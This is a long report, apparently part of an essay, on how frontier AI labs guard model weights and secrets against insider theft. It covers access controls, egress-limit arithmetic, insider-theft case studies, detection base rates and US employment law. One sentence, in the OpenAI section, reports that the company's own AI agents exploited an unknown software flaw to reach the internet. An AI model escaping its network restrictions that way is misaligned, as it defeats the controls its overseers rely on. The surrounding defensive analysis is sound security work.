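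Keeping weights on servers removes the need for most of these requests, since staff can do most of their work through an interface. RAND pointed out that knowledge of a model's architecture is much harder to restrict, because more people need it and an engineer can carry it away in their head.

Once a lab gives outsiders a copy of a model's weights, its access limits no longer protect that copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. One of the reports it cited concerned Meta's LLaMA, which the company had shared with approved researchers in 2023 before someone posted it online.

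### Whom Anthropic's controls cover

The February 2026 report describes controls that Anthropic had added or kept. The second-person rule covered weights and "other sensitive resources". Only company-managed devices could log in to systems containing weights, and employees' machines could run only approved software. Technical controls prevented anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's secure perimeter. Users of privileged cloud accounts had to log in again every hour, and the most sensitive systems refused even valid credentials from unapproved networks.

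Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. All other insiders are "basic." The ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so it does not cover the employees who use the two-person system for weights. An engineer who decides alone to abuse an approved session is outside the standard, even if the plan is crude.

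The two-person rule still has some use against such an engineer, since it creates a record and involves a colleague. But Anthropic did not claim that the rule was enough, and said in the 2026 report that defending against sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers would require security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and under its ASL-3 standard Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique published online, argues that these must include espionage teams at the cloud companies. If so, the security of the weights depends on the providers' own controls. In its 2025 report, Anthropic required such partners to have equivalent protection, including defences against insiders, approval for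 access to models and audit logs. The dispute is therefore about how well Anthropic can verify those controls.

In 2026, a few contractors working for Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. They had this access for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes.

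Nobody took weights or customer data, so keeping the weights on servers worked as intended. But the contractors could still use the model without permission. Anthropic, like Google in Ding's case, learned of the problem from outside the company.

### OpenAI's closed projects and connections

OpenAI tightened its security controls during 2024 and 2025, according to a Financial Times report citing several people close to the company. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* says the work sped up after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI also vetted staff more closely.

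OpenAI's main change to access was "information tenting", which *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) describes as a limit on who can reach sensitive algorithms and new products. Only people admitted to a project can see its material. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI used the system while developing its o1 model, and the tents kept each team's code, data and even conversations separate.

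The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* explains that OpenAI also adopted a "deny-by-default" rule for outbound traffic, so an internal system cannot connect to the internet unless someone has explicitly approved the connection. The company cut some systems off from other networks altogether and installed fingerprint scanners at the entrances to sensitive areas.

These accounts all rely on the same unnamed sources. OpenAI publicly said only that it was "investing heavily" in security and privacy, and denied that it was reacting to a specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. How well these controls work depends heavily on details that outsiders don't have. A tent of 20 people protects a secret much better than one of 600, and a deny-by-default rule is weaker if staff approve exceptions easily.

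The measures also do little to stop distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. Anyone can collect the answers through the ordinary public service, without entering a tent or accessing the weights. To stop distillation, a lab has to watch how its customers use the model.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated testing environments and additional monitoring, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Rep. Lieu's office. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own AI agents had earlier exploited an unknown flaw in a software tool to reach the internet. A human intruder who found such a flaw could also get around a rule against outside connections.

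### What an egress limit protects

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a system, whereas a deny-by-default rule restricts where it can go. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* described "preliminary" limits on traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights. The company hoped eventually to set the rate so low that a thief who had broken through most other defences would still find it very hard to remove the weights before someone noticed. It said that working on the limits had already forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

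Neither that description nor the February 2026 report gives the rate, so this example assumes ten million bits a second. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Transferring it at that rate would take 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. The table compares this with 3,000 pages of documents, assuming 3 kilobytes for a page of plain text and 100 kilobytes for a page stored as an image.

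| Material | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at one byte each | 1 terabyte | About 9 days | About 93 days |
| The same model at half a byte per parameter | 500 gigabytes | About 5 days | About 46 days |
| 3,000 pages as images | 300 megabytes | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3,000 pages as plain text | 9 megabytes | 7 seconds | 72 seconds |

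An egress limit therefore protects weights but gives almost no protection to documents, code or algorithmic insights. Even if all of the roughly 14,000 pages Ding took had been images, they would have passed through the slower link in about three hours. Lowering the limit further would not solve this, because a rate slow enough to make 3,000 pages take a month to transfer would make the connection useless for ordinary work.

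A limit on transfer speed protects weights only if someone notices the transfer before it ends. If a security team detects unusual traffic after two days, a thief sending a one-terabyte file at 10 megabits a second will have about a fifth of it, compared with about 2 per cent at 1 megabit a second. If no one detects the transfer, the thief will have the whole file in three months even at the slower speed.

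A limit on outbound data also has to leave room for legitimate traffic, and RAND noted that serving customers online restricts how far a lab can isolate its models. If a group of servers sends customers a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, it needs 32 megabits a second, so a limit of 1 or even 10 megabits a second would shut down the service. With a limit of 40, a thief using only the spare capacity would need between 11 and 12 days to remove a terabyte. A lab can do better by separating the systems that send answers to customers from those that store the full model file, and applying a much lower limit to the storage systems.

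The bandwidth limit has to apply to the combined traffic on all outbound links, because ten links capped at 1 megabit a second can together carry 10 megabits a second. A network limit also does not stop someone from removing a storage drive from a server, so the lab needs encrypted disks and control over who enters the data centre.

### Three thieves with different amounts of time

Access limits and data-loss prevention work best against an employee who decides to leave and copies as much as possible in their last few weeks. They have little time to learn what the software detects and will probably use a familiar route, such as a personal cloud account. A ban on uploads to personal storage could stop the transfer, and a limit on the number of files could expose it. Need-to-know groups would limit the loss to the employee's current projects. The employee would still leave with whatever they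 remembered and any documents they had copied before the lab tightened its rules.

An insider working for an intelligence service can take much less at a time. Ten pages a week comes to 1,000 pages in 100 weeks, and no single week would look unusual for someone whose job involves reading such documents. A colleague would approve this person's requests because the work was real. The service could also supply a camera, so the insider could photograph documents without sending anything over the lab's network. Need-to-know groups are probably the most useful control here because they limit the total that even a very patient insider can reach, as long as the lab withdraws old permissions.

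Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest "canary traps" at level 4, in which a lab plants false information and can give each person a different version to trace a leak. The lab can trace the leak only if it sees the leaked copy, which an intelligence service would have good reason to hide.

An intruder with a stolen password faces the most obstacles. Anthropic's physical security keys work only with the genuine website, so they would defeat a fake login page like the one in the July 2026 phishing campaign. A thief who steals a login session must still connect from an approved network and needs a second employee's consent to access weights. If the session lasts an hour and the outgoing link carries 10 megabits a second, the thief can remove at most 4.5 gigabytes, less than 0.5 per cent of a one-terabyte model.

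That hour is more than enough time to steal documents. An intruder who takes control of an employee's laptop is also using an approved device, often on an approved network, and can read whatever the employee can without anyone's approval. Requiring a second person's approval would be impractical for the code and design notes that engineers open every day, so the lab has to rely on narrow permissions and on detecting unusual account activity.

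## Whether behaviour predicts insider theft

Unusual activity on an account is a useful warning only if thieves show it more often than their colleagues do. Researchers have looked for such warnings for more than 20 years, but most of what they know comes from cases where the thief was caught.

### Two patterns in 48 prosecuted thefts

The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University has collected cases of insider crime since 2002. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) covers 48 of these cases, in which someone stole confidential information from an employer. All 48 took place in the United States and were prosecuted there. The researchers reconstructed them from court records and press reports.

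According to a book chapter on InformIT, researchers who had earlier found one distinct pattern in almost every case of insider computer sabotage could not find a single pattern for insider theft. They settled on two overlapping patterns instead.

An "entitled independent" acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. The 27 entitled independents tended to feel that the work was theirs, and fewer than a quarter of them tried to deceive the company while taking the information. More than a third had no specific plan for it and took it in case they ever needed it.

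An "ambitious leader" recruits other people to steal for some larger purpose, such as starting a competing company. The 21 cases of this kind involved more planning and more lies. In just over half of them, the leader had permission to see only part of what they wanted and had to find another way to get the rest. One woman sent documents to a company abroad for almost two years before she resigned.

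| Share of cases | Entitled independents (27) | Ambitious leaders (21) | All (48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed signs of dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% | 23% |
| Stole within their own area of work | 74% | 86% | 79% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| Started stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% | 29% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% | 56% |
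| Used explicit deception | 22% | 43% | 31% |

A lab that watched only for unhappy employees would have missed more than three-quarters of these thieves. Most also stole from their own area of work, where opening the files was part of the job.

The figure for theft within a month of resigning counts anyone who took anything in that month. It would include Linwei Ding, who uploaded 66 files 24 days before he resigned from Google but had taken more than 1,000 others much earlier. The groups are also small, so one more case would move a percentage for the ambitious leaders by almost five points.

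In 12 of the 48 cases, the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or company. Moore and colleagues classed all 12 as ambitious leaders, reasoning that a wish to help another country works like recruitment by a leader. That category mixes founders who led a group of colleagues with people who may have had a foreign employer or government in mind from the start, so a lab can't use it to tell self-motivated insiders from those acting on instructions.

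### Why a study of thieves cannot predict theft

The CERT study had no comparison group of employees who did not steal, so it cannot show how much a warning sign should raise suspicion. That depends on how common the sign is among honest employees as well as among thieves. Suppose that five people in a company of 5,000 are thieves and that 90 per cent of thieves have recently had a bad performance review. If 90 per cent of honest employees have had one too, an employee with a bad review still has only a one in 1,000 chance of being a thief. If only 9 per cent of honest employees have had one, the chance rises to about one in 100.

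Moore and colleagues wrote that their findings could not be generalised with any confidence, and offered them as hypotheses for others to test.

Shaw and Stock (2011), in *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, drew on the CERT cases, surveys and their own work as psychologists advising companies. They reported that about 65 per cent of thieves had already accepted a job with a competitor or started a company when they stole, and that 75 per cent took material they had permission to open. Non-technical staff discovered most of the thefts, for example when a colleague reported something odd or a customer mentioned that a former employee had approached them. The tip that exposed Ding similarly came from an outsider.

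The review also describes a "critical pathway" to theft, which Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, later applied to spies, leakers and violent employees. It has four parts, which tend to occur in this order:

- personal predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules, a psychiatric condition that affects judgement, or contacts with an adversary
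- stress, from debt, illness, a divorce or a missed promotion
- concerning behaviour that colleagues can see, such as conflicts, missed work or security violations
- a poor response by the employer, which may ignore the behaviour or dismiss the person without first removing their access

One of Shaw and Stock's cases followed all four steps. An employee, who blamed others for his problems, separated from his wife, received a review he thought unfair and could not get the transfer he wanted. He began to miss meetings and deadlines, and complained about his managers to the chief executive. The managers did not realise how angry he was. He downloaded valuable programming information while supposedly on holiday, then lied about when he was leaving and where he was going.

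Many people get divorced, resent a review and miss deadlines without taking anything, even though that sequence convincingly explains a theft after the fact. Shaw and Sellers cite research in which 92 per cent of insiders had suffered at least one setback at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government. The setbacks included poor reviews, stressful conditions and problems with colleagues, which are so common that the figure might be nearly as high among people who never spied.

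Shaw and Stock acknowledged that no controlled studies had yet compared people with these characteristics to people without them. Four years later, Shaw and Sellers still called the ability to predict who would act "not well established". They suggested adding up points for each factor to help investigators decide whom to look at first.

The model's developers have since run a pilot with a comparison group. They scored trusted employees, people referred for investigation and known offenders, and the average score rose from each group to the next. This is encouraging, but a lab also needs to know how many trusted employees score as high as a typical offender. Even if the two averages are far apart, innocent people above any useful threshold could still greatly outnumber thieves.

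Shaw and Stock quote a survey in which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, asked people who had left their jobs whether they had taken company data. Of those with a negative view of the company, 61 per cent said yes, compared with 26 per cent of those with a favourable view. This rough comparison suggests that resentment matters, at least for taking data of some kind. But 59 per cent of all the leavers had taken something, so much of what they did must have been less serious than stealing a lab's training methods.

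### How rare thieves defeat a good test

Even when a test's error rates are known, most of the people it flags may be innocent if few people steal. As an invented example, suppose that five of a lab's 5,000 employees steal secrets in a given year, and that a test catches 80 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. That would be very good for a measure of human behaviour. The lab could give the test to all its staff, or only to the 100 people who leave that year, including three of the five thieves.

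| | All staff | Leavers only |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 5,000 | 100 |
| Thieves among them | 5 | 3 |
| Thieves flagged, on average | 4 | 2.4 |
| Innocent people flagged, on average | About 100 | About 2 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 4% | About 55% |
| Thieves never tested | 0 | 2 |

If the lab tested all its staff, it would investigate 25 innocent people for every thief it flagged. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to 0.08 per cent. If the lab tested only leavers, more than half the flags would be correct even at the 2 per cent rate, because 3 per cent of leavers are thieves, compared with 0.1 per cent of all staff. But the lab would find only 2.4 of its five thieves on average, and it would not test the two who stay.

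A lab that screens its whole staff can improve the result by checking the flagged employees a second time. If the second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will leave about three thieves and two innocent people, so about 62 per cent of the remaining flags will be right. The two checks must rely on different evidence, and a manager who already knows that the software flagged someone is not an independent check.

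Monitoring software tests people more often than once a year, which increases the number of false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of a staff of 5,000 every day, investigators would get about 100 false alarms a day.

### Watching people who leave

The arithmetic supports departure monitoring, which means closer scrutiny of employees who are about to leave. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) describes how it would work. When employees are hired, they agree that the company owns its information and may review what they do with it. The personnel department tracks who can open the most valuable material and tells the security team as soon as one of those employees resigns.

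The security team then checks that person's logs for large downloads, transfers to personal accounts and access to files unrelated to their work, and keeps monitoring until their last day. If something looks wrong, the team asks the people responsible for the data whether there is an innocent reason. The company can ask the employee about its findings at the exit interview. As in any departure review, it then recovers the person's devices and closes their accounts, including any shared with colleagues.

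A company that deletes its logs after 30 days can't review an employee's activity for the 60 days before a resignation. It also has to decide whether to let the employee keep working after giving notice. Cutting off access on the day of the resignation prevents further theft, but the company loses two weeks of work and may offend an honest employee. If it leaves access in place, someone has to monitor how the employee uses it.

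To find out how far back to look, Moore and colleagues went through the 93 thefts of intellectual property then in the CERT database. Only 26 had the right sequence of events and exact enough dates. For these, they measured the time between each thief's last known theft and their departure, then fitted a simple curve. Under this curve, counting back from the last day at work, each day has about a 2 per cent chance of being the day of the last theft, provided that no theft came after it. The chance that the last theft falls within 60 days of leaving is therefore 1 − 0.9795⁶⁰, or about 70 per cent, and the chance that it falls within three weeks is about a third.

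The 70 per cent figure, which is often the one a company will hear, comes from a curve that fitted the 26 cases poorly, as the researchers acknowledged. It also means only that the logs from those 60 days would include a theft. Somebody would still have to recognise it, and Moore and colleagues left it to later research to work out how to tell theft from ordinary work. They knew of no organisation that had tried the method. But if investigators recognise the last theft, they can search the person's whole history and find the earlier ones.

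Departure monitoring is suited to catching ambitious employees because its assumptions usually hold for them. Moore and colleagues assumed that the company knows in advance that someone is leaving, and that most of the harm comes after the thief leaves and uses the information in a new job. Their sample included only people who had left before anyone discovered the theft, and it excluded spies' theft of classified government information.

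Neither assumption holds for a tasked insider whose intelligence service has told them to stay. The harm begins when the service receives the first file, and no resignation prompts anyone to look at the logs. The service has good reason to keep the person in place, since they can supply new research for as long as they stay. If they leave after five years, a 60-day review will cover about 3 per cent of that time.

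A lab can start the same review for other reasons, such as a promotion or a move to another project. It can also pick people at random, but it would need to do many reviews for this to be effective. If it reviewed 100 of 5,000 employees a year, it would have a 2 per cent chance of reaching any particular thief that year. Reviewing everyone who can open the files a foreign service would most want is more practical. If only 200 people have that access, the lab could look closely at all of them each year.

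### Tests of behaviour analytics

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) software could in principle monitor all employees continuously, including those not planning to leave. Most of the recent tests of this software use a synthetic dataset that Carnegie Mellon researchers created for such tests. It imitates the logs of 1,000 employees of a fictional organisation from January 2010 to May 2011, according to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025).

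*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that software comparing each person with their own normal behaviour found 89 per cent of the insiders in the dataset, but also raised 291 false alarms a day. Checking these at ten minutes each would take about six people working full-time. When the software combined several signals before raising an alarm, it found only half the insiders, but false alarms fell to between 1.5 and 5 a day, which one person could check in under an hour.

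Other tests show the same trade-off. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports that requiring more evidence before an alert cut false alarms from about 80 a day to about 6. Another method in the comparison raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but detected almost nobody. A vendor that advertises a low false-alarm rate should also say how many thieves its software missed.

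The Carnegie Mellon data are synthetic, although the paper on the hybrid framework calls them "real". In *RedChronos*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a detector built on a language model on two versions of the same data, and reported that it matched or beat earlier methods. Some of these researchers work for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. Results on synthetic data do not establish how any of these methods would perform on a company's own staff.

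Thieves are also far too common in the data. In the version that researchers use most, 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious, or 7 per cent. In that population, about 75 per cent of the people flagged by the imaginary test above would be thieves, compared with about 4 per cent in the lab with five thieves among 5,000 people. A detector that does well in a research paper can therefore overwhelm a real security team with false alarms, even if it distinguishes thieves from other employees equally well in both settings.

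Invented employees are probably also easier to understand than real ones. *Chimera* (2025) points out that researchers designed both the honest behaviour and the thefts in such datasets, and that detectors often raise many false alarms and adapt poorly to new organisations. Real logs are hard to use instead because labelling them is expensive. Someone has to decide which of millions of events were thefts, and any undiscovered thefts will be mislabelled.

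Language models may be better at reading a sequence of events. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested ten of them on the records of another simulated company. All ten connected the steps of a theft in which an employee copied files in bulk, packed them into an archive and moved it. But this benchmark also filters out isolated events before the main ranking, which excluded a simulated employee whose only offence was leaving a secret in code. Any system that requires several signals could likewise miss an insider who photographs ten pages a week and never produces a second signal.

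The best results on real companies come from detecting intruders rather than insiders. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of the system's alerts and found 80 per cent of them correct. Intruders often leave malware or a series of strange logins behind them, but an employee who steals files that the job requires them to open may leave neither. The customers graded only some of the alerts, and their grades don't measure how much the system missed.

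UEBA can still help a lab, because records of unusual activity are useful to investigators who already have a reason to look at someone. But in these tests the software was much better at ranking people for a closer look than at identifying thieves, so an alert alone is too weak a reason to accuse anyone.

### Nationality and foreign travel

Some researchers would add ties to another country to the list of warning signs. Moore and colleagues wrote in 2011 of the 12 thefts meant to benefit a foreign government or company that loyalty to the thief's native country "trumped loyalty to the employer". Shaw and Sellers treat a history of immigration or travel to or from places linked with an adversary as a potential indicator. Supporters can also argue that a foreign service can reach people more easily when they visit its territory, and can put pressure on relatives who live there.

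Like the rest of the case studies, this evidence leaves out honest employees with the same ties, and a frontier lab has many of them. Suppose, again for illustration, that 2,000 of the lab's 5,000 employees come from abroad and that three of the five thieves are among them. Employees from abroad would then be more than twice as likely as other employees to be thieves. But 1,997 of the 2,000 would be innocent, and a lab that investigated only this group would miss the other two thieves.

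The real ratio might be higher or lower, and past cases are a poor guide to it. If investigators look harder at employees from China, they will find more of those employees' thefts, and the record will seem to justify even more scrutiny. An intelligence service that knows a lab distrusts certain nationalities can also recruit someone of a different nationality. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow, was an American who worked for the FBI.

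Travel is an equally imprecise sign. Shaw and Sellers give the example of Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba. They mention her summers with family in Puerto Rico, a US territory, and a year of college in Madrid, where Cuba may have recruited her. Thousands of American students spend a year in Europe, and almost none become spies.

Supporters of these indicators reply that nobody should use them alone. Shaw and Sellers say that only a small minority of people with such characteristics ever act, and only after further stress. In their model, a trip abroad would add to suspicion that already existed for other reasons. This is a fair defence of considering travel as one item in an investigation, but a much weaker defence of considering nationality, which doesn't change when an employee starts to steal and so can't help show when they became a threat. Treating staff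 differently because of where they come from also raises problems under discrimination law.

A discrepancy between an employee's travel and their records or stated whereabouts is usually more informative than the trip itself. One of the thieves in the CERT cases travelled abroad and connected to the company's systems remotely over several years while claiming to be on sick leave. Ding's badge opened doors in California while he was in China, which would have been just as suspicious if he had been in Canada. A lab can check for such discrepancies without knowing anyone's nationality.

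A lab can also ask everyone with access to its most sensitive work to report foreign trips, whatever their citizenship. The main benefit is that the security team can warn travellers how someone might approach them and ask afterwards whether anyone did.

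## What a private company may do in counterintelligence

Most of a lab's powers against spies come from employing its staff and owning its building and computers. As an employer, for example, it can require staff to report foreign trips. It doesn't need the government's permission to look for a thief among its staff. But it has no police powers, and the laws that protect employees' privacy and jobs apply even when it suspects the right person.

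### What a lab can do by itself

A US company may generally record what its staff do on its laptops, networks and accounts if it clearly tells them so. It usually does this in a policy that new employees sign and in a message at login. The policy should mention anything employees might not expect, such as software that decrypts web traffic or a log of the questions they ask an internal AI tool. Records of this kind contained the questions that Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly asked about OpenAI's meeting rooms.

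A lab may also set conditions on employment. It can check applicants' degrees, references and court records, forbid staff to work for a competitor at the same time, and require them to report outside jobs, foreign payments and strangers who ask about their work. Its security team can then check these reports against public sources, including many company registers and conference programmes, and look for undeclared start-ups without accessing anyone's private accounts.

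Staff briefings raise the fewest legal problems. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal described OpenAI's training, in an article that Mint carried. OpenAI tells employees that competitors as well as states may offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. It advises them to use laptop privacy screens on public transport, and often repeats its warnings on Slack. In one story from the training, foreign spies sent a blonde woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia, then a red-haired woman, then a young man. Telling such stories takes little effort, but nobody has published evidence of how often they lead an employee to report an approach.

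A lab may plant canary traps, such as false design notes, on its own servers. It has to be more careful about sending real technology to a suspected foreign officer as bait, because that could be an illegal export. GE Aviation was already working with the FBI when its engineer emailed a document to Xu Yanjun.

The lab can search its meeting rooms, desks and laptops, and can make bag checks a condition of entering or leaving. OpenAI's security staff found the second recorder by opening Alfozan's bag. In 2020, California's Supreme Court ruled that Apple had to pay shop staff for the time they spent waiting for such checks. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not private companies. But if FBI agents direct a company's guards to open a bag, a court may treat the guards as the government's agents and ask whether they needed a warrant. A lab that has called the FBI therefore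 has to keep track of which searches it initiated itself.

A private company can refer a case to law enforcement at any time, without first proving a crime or a motive. OpenAI said it used its own models to work out what a recorder found in a conference room was and who had planted it, then went to the FBI, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

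Labs are hiring specialists to do this work. Anthropic had recruited 33 people for counterintelligence by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* puts most salaries for such jobs between $200,000 and $500,000. It also describes a former CIA officer who teaches executives to recognise spies in apparently chance meetings at gyms and coffee shops. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA too. These recruits know how intelligence services operate, but they have no more legal power than any other employee.

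### Listening in, reading mail and hacking back

The federal Wiretap Act forbids using a device to intercept phone calls, electronic messages in transit, or spoken conversations that the speakers reasonably expect to be private. Prosecutors charged Alfozan under this law, which could bring him a $250,000 fine, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). They said his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both, according to AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The same law would apply to a security manager who hid a microphone at a suspect's desk, even if the goal was to catch a spy.

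The main exception is consent, and under federal law one participant's consent is generally enough. An engineer could therefore secretly record a stranger who kept asking about unpublished work. California requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation, with exceptions for recordings made to gather evidence of a few crimes, including extortion and bribery. The same recording might be illegal if the engineer made it in a private room in San Francisco before the stranger had offered any money.

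The Stored Communications Act protects messages that a service provider already holds. The Act exempts the provider itself, so a company may read mail on its own system, but it may not log in to an employee's personal account without permission. In 2008, a federal court in New York ruled that the fitness company Pure Power Boot Camp had broken the Act by reading a former employee's private email about opening a rival gym, even though he had left the password it used saved on a work computer.

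A lab that sees an upload to a personal account can therefore record the transfer but not trace the file after that. In Linwei Ding's case, the FBI obtained warrants for his home and his Google Cloud account, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Google ran the service to which its employee sent the files, as few other labs would.

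The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to enter a computer without authorisation, and it has no exception for victims who want their property back. A lab that traced its stolen weights to a foreign server could not legally break in to delete them. This "hacking back" might also hit the wrong target, since intruders often store files on machines belonging to other victims. A bill introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 would have allowed victims some countermeasures, but it never passed. Planting a document with a link that reveals the internet address of anyone who opens it is much less risky than planting code that searches or damages the reader's machine.

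The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is of limited use against a lab's own staff. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people do not violate the Act merely by misusing information they have permission to open. An engineer who opens design documents for work and then takes them usually has not violated it, so prosecutors rely on trade secret statutes instead.

### Lie detectors, background checks and California law

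Intelligence agencies routinely give their staff lie-detector tests. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act forbids most private employers to require such a test, or even to ask for one. It makes an exception for investigations of a specific loss, including industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the missing property, and the company must have reasonable grounds for suspicion and explain them in writing. The company still cannot dismiss someone solely for failing or refusing the test. The ban may not weaken labs' security much, since spies can pass these tests. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

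The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a company pays an outside firm for a background check, and it covers much more than credit. The company has to tell the applicant about the check in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. A lab therefore cannot secretly commission a report on an applicant and then reject them without explanation.

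The rules are looser once the lab suspects an employee of misconduct. An outside investigator can then usually work without the employee's permission. This matters because asking for permission would warn a thief, who could then delete the evidence. If the lab punishes the employee, it has to give them only a summary of the investigation, which need not name its sources.

California, where most of the leading labs have their headquarters, adds its own limits. Its main privacy law requires larger companies to tell employees what personal information they collect and why, and to collect no more than they reasonably need. A lab can therefore justify logging every download of a secret training recipe more easily than recording everything its staff type at home. Employees can ask to see their data, but exceptions let a company cooperate with law enforcement and defend legal claims. Another state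 law bars employers from demanding passwords to personal social media accounts.

California also refuses to enforce almost all non-compete agreements, which bar people from joining a competitor after they leave, so a researcher can resign and start at a rival within days. The lab can still enforce the researcher's confidentiality agreement, but a state appeals court ruled in 2002 that an employer cannot block a new job just because the person would inevitably use its secrets there. These limits make it harder for a lab to guard against ambitious insiders, but they hardly affect an intelligence service that wants its recruit to stay at the lab.

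### Nationality, citizenship and export controls

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race or national origin in hiring, dismissal and treatment at work. A lab that searched the bags of only its Chinese-born engineers would probably break this law. Title VII has a national security exception, but only for jobs with security requirements that come from a federal statute or presidential order. A company cannot create such a requirement by deciding that a job is sensitive.

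The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. It doesn't cover people on temporary work visas, though Title VII still protects them from discrimination by national origin. A lab may restrict a job to citizens if a law, regulation or government contract requires it, but not because its executives think it would be safer.

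Export-control rules require a lab to ask about citizenship and immigration status, even though it must not discriminate on those grounds. The Commerce Department treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and the company may need a licence for it. Sharing a file, having a conversation or letting someone see a screen can count as a release. This does not apply to published research or to technology outside the controls. For everything else, a lab has to know who on a project counts as a foreign person.

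Companies have got into trouble by applying these rules too broadly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle allegations that it had demanded extra documents from permanent residents as part of its export checks. The Department of Justice sued SpaceX that year, alleging that the company had turned away refugees and people with asylum by wrongly claiming that export law forbade it to hire them. The department dropped the case in 2025.

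A safer method is to keep the export check separate from the hiring decision. The lab can ask everyone joining a controlled project whether they are a citizen, permanent resident, refugee or person granted asylum. Only if the answer is no does it ask for their country of citizenship and then decide whether it needs a licence.

The export-control check cannot identify a spy, because it tests immigration status rather than loyalty. Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reports that Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020. OpenAI could therefore treat him like an American for export purposes. It might have needed a licence to show a harmless colleague on a work visa the same file.

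*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that risk-based vetting would let American labs protect national security and keep recruiting the world's best researchers. The lawful way to do this is to base the checks on the job. Everyone with access to the model weights, including US-born staff, would answer the same questions about debts, outside income and pressure from a foreign government. The lab would also have to judge the answers consistently. If it always excused an American's foreign business partner but never a Chinese engineer's, using the same questionnaire for both would not protect it from a discrimination claim.

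### What only the government can do

A company usually reaches the limit of its powers when it needs to find out whom an employee is working for. The table compares what a company and the government can each do in a typical case.

| What investigators need | What the lab can do alone | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on a suspect's own phone | Ask to see them | Search the phone with a warrant |
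| Private conversations with a suspected handler | Ask the employee to report them | Intercept them with a court order |
| Files in a personal account | Check its own record of the upload | Obtain them from the provider with a warrant |
| Links to an intelligence service | Search public records and published sanctions lists | Search watch lists and intelligence files |
| A candidate's history abroad | Call referees and hire a screening firm | Run a clearance investigation if the job qualifies |
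| A suspect who is about to leave the country | Cut off access and dismiss them | Arrest them |

The last row is often the most urgent. Twitter had no power to stop Ali Alzabarah leaving for Saudi Arabia, whereas the FBI could arrest Alfozan before his flight. The first row mattered just as much in Alfozan's case. OpenAI had its own logs and camera footage, but his messages with a member of the Saudi royal family were on his phone, where investigators found them. Metz and Mekelburg report that the government also discovered he was applying to a leadership programme run by the Riyadh-based Misk Foundation.

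The government can also search in secret. The FBI suspected Keith Gartenlaub, a Boeing engineer, of helping China obtain military aircraft designs, and a special intelligence court authorised agents to search his home and computer. They did so in January 2014, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Gartenlaub*. The agents found child pornography, and prosecutors charged him with possessing it but never with spying. An employer with the power to search homes on suspicion would have searched his too, without first having to persuade a judge.

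### Intelligence for the labs

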